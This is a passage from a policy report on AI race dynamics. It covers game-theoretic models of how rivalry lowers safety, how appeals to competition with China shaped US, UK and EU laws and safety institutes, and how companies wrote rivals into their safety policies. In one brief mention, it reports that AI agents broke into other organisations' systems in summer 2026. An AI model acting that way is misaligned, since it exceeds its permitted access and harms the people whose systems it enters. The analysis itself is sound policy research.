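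More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With enmity and μ both at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though presumably only a handful could win a race today. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A unity appeal could encourage mergers, but if it unites a country's developers against a foreign enemy, it reduces the number of competitors while raising enmity towards the one that remains.

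### What if the better team can lose?

In real research, the stronger team sometimes loses, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds this into the model. States still choose between safety and performance, but a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the higher score always wins.

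More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to give up safety for an advantage that probably won't settle the contest. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States will compete less if they learn they are far apart, but will drastically cut safety to win if they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge becomes more dangerous than the lack of it at a decisiveness of about 6.

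So speakers who say that the race is nearly over, or that a small lead will settle it, could increase the risk even if they say nothing hostile about China. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could have this effect. In 2023 they described excitement about language models as hype because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example looks weaker now that many expect it within ten years, but the warning still applies to any such claim that turns out to be false.

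They also explain that enmity can be high either because the competitors are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be disastrous whoever won. Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins in general appeals to the second reason. Demonising the rival and exaggerating the prize therefore both raise enmity, and a politician who gets along well with Xi can still raise it.

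In two extensions of the model, developers take even less care. The basic version counts only the winner's precautions. The first extension adds the loser's, because a developer in second place also trains and tests dangerous systems. Each state then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The second extension assumes that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. A democracy then chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners.

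This second extension is relevant to the claim that China has no guardrails. American developers who believe this claim have a reason to be less careful themselves, whether or not it is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues base their assumption on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would weigh an AI disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the supposed missile gap. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up, but the Americans built missiles faster instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

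According to the model, states should compete less once they learn that one is far ahead, but the American build-up continued after the 1961 estimate showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. This gives a reason to doubt that correcting a false alarm will end a race, though the case does fit the claim that a false alarm can start one.

### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

Aschenbrenner thinks so, and the formula *g*/*e* gives the same result. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once and can't wait to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, two states may learn more about a technology, and each decides whether to deploy it yet. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so it is the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that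 waits may learn to make the same version safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

When enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, it holds off on deploying its technology. Catching up then raises the risk, as is usually assumed. But when enmity is high and the lagging state's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, it gambles by deploying too early. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

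The paper compares developers to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to take a short cut is slightly behind and desperate to win.

In the model with two rivals, the laggard deploys its cruder technology early roughly when enmity multiplied by the chance that the technology works exceeds some threshold. The proof also needs assumptions about how risky the different versions are and how fast states learn. A bitter rival with a modest chance of success can therefore be as dangerous as a milder rival with a good chance. The leader may respond by deploying early too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

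Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on safety. The plan might work if China were far enough behind to give up. But if China were behind, frightened and still able to deploy something powerful, a larger American lead could make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that other countries should help the country that is behind or hold it back, and think it may be better to reduce enmity.

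They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is set at 0.3 and each use of the most powerful version a state can build carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one of them is ahead. If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Researchers who lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Lowering the risk much further would reduce that chance again.

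Small safety improvements are most dangerous between mild rivals, who would otherwise have held back from deploying the riskiest version. Bitter rivals may well deploy it anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. This supports the case for sharing ways of keeping AI under control with an adversary, as the United States did with locks for nuclear weapons. It also suggests that small improvements could do harm between countries that don't fear each other much.

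In all their versions of the race, enmity itself has a simpler effect. Whenever higher enmity changes the risk, it raises it.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

The percentages in these models are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which few people believe about AI. Industry leaders' estimates are closer to the 10% chance of catastrophe that Douthat raised with Trump.

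If this assumption is changed so that complete carelessness leads to disaster only 10% of the time, and the gap stays at 0.2, the chance of disaster is the same at enmities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The trailing team can now overtake the leader by giving up two percentage points of its chance of success. Even at an enmity of 0.25, a rival's victory would be more than ten times as bad for it as that loss, so it cuts safety to overtake whenever it can. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the other team could not overtake it even by giving up all its safety. At that level, the chance of disaster is 8%.

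When the technology is less dangerous, even mild rivals cut almost every corner they can, and enmity would have to fall to about 0.02 before they stopped. Gentler language about China would make little difference in such a race. A larger gap would help, as would a rule that stops both sides from going below a certain level of safety. People who think AI is extremely dangerous have more reason to worry about demonisation than people who think the danger is real but modest.

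All three models also assume that safety measures reduce performance. If a precaution has no effect on performance, or makes a product better, a developer can take it without falling behind. The models can't show how often this happens, and Abiri's evidence on regulation doesn't settle it either. The models also assume that competitors act by calculation and know how much each of them minds losing. Real officials may misjudge that badly, and a company's safety staff may insist on a test even if the company falls behind as a result.

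### From speeches to safety levels

The most important gap for this report is that every model assumes a fixed level of enmity from the start. The models show what follows if enmity is high, but not that speeches raise it. Blaming an appeal to rivalry for a dangerous decision also requires evidence that the appeal changed how much the people in charge minded losing, or how close they thought the rival was, and that they took less care as a result.

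There is little evidence on whether nationalist speeches increase enmity. The nationalist message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had no clear effect on members of the public, but executives and officials choose safety levels. Many of them may already have been hostile, in which case the speeches would reflect their enmity more than cause it.

Much of the writing on the second point argues by analogy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Their warning is plausible and describes enmity close to 1, but it is a prediction about how officials might think.

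Stafford and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, point to the first atomic bomb test. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists were still worried when they tested the bomb in July 1945. Both groups attribute the decision to go ahead partly to the fear that Germany would get a bomb first.

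Fear of Germany can't explain the test itself, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. If rivalry led the physicists to accept the risk, it did so mostly by creating a programme that could continue without the original rival.

A better test would compare how long developers tested their models, or which safeguards they dropped, before and after they came to believe a rival was close. Some AI companies have written a condition about rivals being close into their safety commitments, which makes their behaviour easier to check than governments' behaviour.

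## What have these appeals done to laws and public safety bodies?

Appeals to rivalry appear to have seldom blocked a safety rule. More often, they have given politicians a reason for something they already meant to do. Governments rarely write conditions about rivals into law, so the evidence for this is the reasons they give when they veto a bill, revoke an order or rename an institute, and what happened before and after. The clearest effect of these appeals has been on the purpose of America's public AI safety institute.

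Politicians may not give their real reasons for a decision, so it also helps to check whether they had planned it before the appeal, and whether the same appeal failed elsewhere.

| Decision | Who invoked a rival | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | OpenAI and a campaign website | Weak |
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump's advisers, mostly afterwards | Weak |
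| Refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 | Vance, for the United States | Moderate for America, very weak for Britain |
| Renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute, February 2025 | Nobody very directly | Weak |
| Change of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, June 2025 | The Commerce Department | Fairly strong for its new tasks |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, defeated July 2025 | Its supporters in Congress | The appeal failed |
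| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Trump | Moderate, mainly as a justification |
| Delay of EU rules, 2026 | European politicians and companies, about America as well as China | Moderate |

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

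Opponents used China as an argument against the bill, but it was a small part of their written case. According to Transformer, the investor-funded website stopsb1047.com warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that federal rules would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". Most of the letter was about other concerns, such as companies leaving California and the federal government's greater expertise on weapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) didn't mention China when it asked Newsom for a veto, citing concerns about small businesses, open models and a patchwork of state rules.

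Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also had supporters with military credentials, who evidently did not think the bill would help foreign adversaries. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, lists Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

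In his veto message, Newsom (2024) named no foreign rival. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public would have a false sense of security. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, which it had used China to support, that California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI.

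Newsom's objections would justify a broader law at least as well as no law, so they may not fully explain his veto. He boasted in the same message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he plainly didn't want to harm them. Prominent members of his own party in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. He therefore had enough reasons to veto it without considering rivalry with China. Appeals to that rivalry may have helped to recruit some of the bill's opponents, but nobody has shown that they did.

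### Biden's order and the institute that survived it

The revocation of Biden's AI order is the clearest case of a justification that came after the decision. Republicans had promised to revoke the order months before David Sacks cited DeepSeek as a reason for doing so. In their platform, they complained that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, but the passage did not mention China. Trump revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other measures, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

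Rivalry may have had more influence on what replaced the order. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed a new order that made American dominance the goal of AI policy and asked for the plan that became "Winning the Race". He did not replace the old order's requirement to report safety tests.

One public body from the Biden years survived. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, which tested new models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. He said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", an attack on the previous administration more than on China.

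CAISI's new tasks reflect the rivalry with China more clearly. Lutnick asked it to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and check them for back doors, to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments, and to keep American standards dominant. That September, CAISI published a study of DeepSeek's models, which it judged weaker than the best American ones and much easier to hijack. It also kept the job of testing American models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

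The evidence for an effect is better here than in the other American cases, because the department made rivalry with China part of the institute's job. It is less clear whether that was bad for safety. An institute that inspects Chinese models may be easier to defend to this administration than one with "safety" in its name, and CAISI might not have survived otherwise. But developers still work with it voluntarily, so it cannot stop a release, and staff who are studying DeepSeek have less time for American models.

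### Paris and London

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 ended with a non-binding declaration that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

Vance's speech explains the American refusal better than any official statement. He said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and, in a passage Abiri quotes, he warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Rivalry was part of his case, but the rules he complained about were mostly European, and they worried him because they applied to American companies. An administration hostile to words like "inclusive" and "sustainable" would probably have disliked the declaration even if China had no AI industry. The declaration required so little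 that the refusal removed no protection and mattered mainly as a signal.

The British government gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, which the ministers denied. A wish to please a powerful ally is worth taking seriously as a motive, but it is different from fear of a rival.

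Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work would not change, but that it would protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". That description could include a hostile state, though the examples ministers emphasised, such as fraud and child abuse images, are mostly the work of criminals. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It has continued to test frontier models and publish results that are awkward for their developers, so the change seems to have done less harm than critics feared.

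### Congress says no to a moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without this moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

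The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had tried to save the measure with a five-year compromise, and he voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed. But the compromise collapsed because both Republicans and Democrats wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. Governors of both parties also defended their states' right to legislate. Enough senators found the threat from China unpersuasive or irrelevant when their own states stood to lose specific protections.

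Republican leaders tried again that November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order with much the same purpose. In it he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation.

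An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

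Trump had wanted to override state laws before he wrote that sentence about adversaries, and he gave other reasons, including the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. The order is therefore better evidence that rivalry is a standard justification than that rivalry caused the policy. Still, the campaign against state laws has had some results. In May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about the original law since he signed it, and that law was mainly about discrimination.

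Utah comes closer to an example of a blocked safety rule. HB 286, written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate. The letter very likely mattered, given that a Republican White House sent it to a Republican leader. It is harder to say how much rivalry motivated the letter, since an administration can also oppose state rules to help companies or protect federal power.

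Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in Utah's June Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### The laws that passed anyway

On 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, Connecticut's SB 5 and the AI laws that California added in September 2026 also went against the federal campaign. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

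The argument about China was not enough to stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though opponents could use it against both. It might still have weakened them, and both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are milder than their first versions. SB 53 dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement of SB 1047. Hochul reduced the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

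Other explanations fit these changes better. Newsom had asked a group of experts what to do after his veto, and they recommended transparency. Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, which is the patchwork argument again. That argument doesn't depend on a foreign enemy, and trade groups usually lead with it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 panel where the association's president, Matt Schruers, complained about state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it. That problem is real, but it does not stem from rivalry with China.

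### Europe's delay

The EU postponed some of its AI rules. The AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved most of these duties to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

The argument for the package was competitiveness, which resembles the appeal to rivalry but is less hostile. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause that summer. The US government was also pressing the EU to go easier on American technology companies, so pressure again came from an ally that Europe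 was competing with.

The delay also had practical causes. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Some delay was likely even if no one had mentioned competition. But the Commission could have used the late standards to justify a short extension for the affected rules, and it instead made the delay part of a wider programme to cut the cost of regulation. Concern about competitiveness probably affected how much the EU postponed. The EU did not drop the high-risk rules, however, and the separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place.

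### The White House accord

In September 2026 Trump asked for AI safety measures, two weeks after saying they weren't needed. On 14 September he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

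Rivalry didn't prevent this agreement. The obvious reasons for it are a summer of incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and public calls from the heads of leading developers for a slower pace. The belief that rules would help China may explain why Trump preferred promises to a law, but he had long disliked regulation in general, and companies nearly always prefer promises.

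US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Companies won't be fined for missing these deadlines, though they will face embarrassment.

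The people in charge come partly from agencies that deal with foreign threats. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Both could do useful work, but the incidents of that summer began inside American companies, and a body designed to catch outsiders could easily miss similar incidents in future.

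### Since the midterms

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

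The campaign against state AI laws has retreated with successive proposals. In 2025 its supporters wanted ten years without most of these laws. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 reduced this to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected even to that, and Fiefia later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: transparency about risks, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan released an outline that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one.

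She may have to proceed without her co-author, Obernolte. He had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could also veto any bill the new Congress passes. Even supporters of regulation invoke the race. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which promises to curb the dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

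Congress has responded more readily to appeals to rivalry when the target was China. In November, lawmakers from both parties tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding restrictions, but they have not yet agreed in this way on any bill about the safety of American models.

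## Does rivalry between companies work the same way?

AI companies argue about one another much as US officials argue about China. The founders of several have said that someone will build very powerful AI whatever happens, that a particular competitor can't be trusted with it, and that a more responsible group should build it first. The effect of rivalry on safety measures is easier to trace for companies than for governments, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both written conditions about competitors into their safety policies. But companies are easier to restrain than states. The largest American ones answer to the same government, and in 2026 two of them paused some of their training although no rule required it.

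### Founded to stop somebody else

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. That December Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI.

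The email became public because Musk later sued the company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* shows how much the founders worried about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was answering a question about salaries, and as a result OpenAI agreed to offer recruits more money. A few days earlier he had told colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be a sensible rule for a single company, but if every company follows it, each will believe its rivals are stronger than those rivals really are.

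Musk soon raised national rivalry too. When China published its AI plan in July 2017, he sent his colleagues a news report about it and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

Two months later the founders expressed the same suspicion of each other. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement either.

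Musk left the board in February 2018, having concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". By Fortune (2024)'s account, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from him as a nonprofit and more than $90 million from other donors, whereas Musk thought it needed billions every year. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to attract that kind of money. Competition with Google was one reason for the change, though large computers would have been expensive without a competitor. (The emails are also a selection. Musk's lawyers chose some of them as exhibits, and OpenAI published others to make its own case.)

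Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. He said in a 2024 podcast interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy its good practices.

Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in 2023. That April, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted a "third option" besides Google and OpenAI. He complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct rather than truthful, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously. A month earlier, after registering xAI, he had signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training more powerful systems for six months.

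OpenAI's founders replied in 2024 that Musk had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Altman's explanation of the lawsuit: "He's a competitor and we're doing well." Musk and Altman may both be right about each other's motives, but that would not be evidence of whose AI is safer.

### Why each company thinks it should lead

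Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another company, Safe Superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues quote its promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Each of these founders distrusted the existing developers and responded by starting a new one.

This can be reasonable from the founder's point of view. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if the existing laboratory builds AGI, but only a 10% chance if he does. If he has a one-in-three chance of winning, his entry lowers the overall risk to about 17%. But suppose the competition makes both laboratories hurry, which adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The overall risk then rises to about 22%, which is higher than if he had stayed out, even though he was right about being more careful. These numbers are invented, and a real founder would have no good way to estimate any of them.

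Companies do hurry in response to rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and a few months later Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, who heads OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. All four can be sincere, because people know their own good intentions but see only their competitors' actions. Companies may also expect a lead to last. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believed this would have both safety and commercial reasons to be among the leaders. Several companies were still competing closely in late 2026,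 which gives the prediction little support but doesn't refute it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI made a later promise, about careless competitors, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had a general pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the pledge with promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

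| Document | Condition | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful competitor is close to AGI | To stop competing and help it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | To stay more protective than that competitor if it loosens its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 | None for the pledge itself, but Anthropic might require weaker safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones | Not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards |
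| Anthropic, 2026 | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |

The 2018 promise takes effect only if OpenAI trusts a competitor. A company founded out of distrust of its competitors is unlikely to decide that one of them deserves its help, and OpenAI has apparently never invoked the promise.

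The 2025 clause lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" in the area where a competitor has been careless. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor did. It must also judge that loosening its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and share information to show that it is still more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version from the company's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI also listed the conditions in the next sentence of that announcement.

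The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing the same request. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a model that its developer can't control is an additional danger even if a competitor has one too. The framework covers both kinds of harm, but the clause does not distinguish between them.

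Two companies that followed this clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its standards above the other's. But every careful developer could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful one, provided it judged that the overall risk hardly changed. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause. Competitors can also affect its decisions without it. Whenever OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models. The framework requires no special announcement for that.

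Anthropic went further by dropping its pledge before any competitor had done what it feared. It called the change a response to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research, though it conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

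This is better evidence that rivalry changed a safety rule than almost anything in the record on legislation, because the company gave rivalry as its reason in the rule itself. The company also rewrote the policy because it had found its lists of required controls too rigid and could not yet specify which tests would show that a model was dangerous. Those are reasons to change how it measures safety, but they don't explain why it should stop promising to pause when safety is inadequate.

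The new promises leave a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and its competitors would not all be careful. Yet this is the kind of race in which people most want a developer to slow down. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, so doubt about the competitors favours going ahead. Because a clear lead is one of the two conditions that oblige Anthropic to delay, an employee who cares about safety has a reason to want the company far ahead.

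Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and to be more open, and the new version does require the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's promises were worth anything.

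In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of the conditions applied. This wording allows a pause without requiring one, but Anthropic did pause some training that summer.

Google's case involves a foreign rival. Its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons had no exception for competition. When it removed the promise in February 2025, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. Military contracts are also lucrative. About 200 DeepMind employees had asked Google the year before to end its military contracts. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology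 for military purposes.

### Unity inside the company

Companies also appeal to unity among their own staff. In 2015 Musk told OpenAI's first employees they were "outmanned and outgunned" but had "right" on their side. Brockman later called the moral high ground the organisation's "biggest tool". It helped with hiring, since some early recruits turned down higher pay elsewhere.

The same feeling can make it hard to object. When Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman about their worries in 2017, they admitted they had kept quiet for fear of losing them as partners. According to a colleague's notes, Altman thought Sutskever and Brockman were distracting the rest of the staff by telling them too much about the dispute.

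In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and he was back within five days. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had said the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission". The directors' position is at least arguable for a charity founded to benefit humanity. But the employees had come to equate the mission with the company, and many of them were about to sell shares at a high price.

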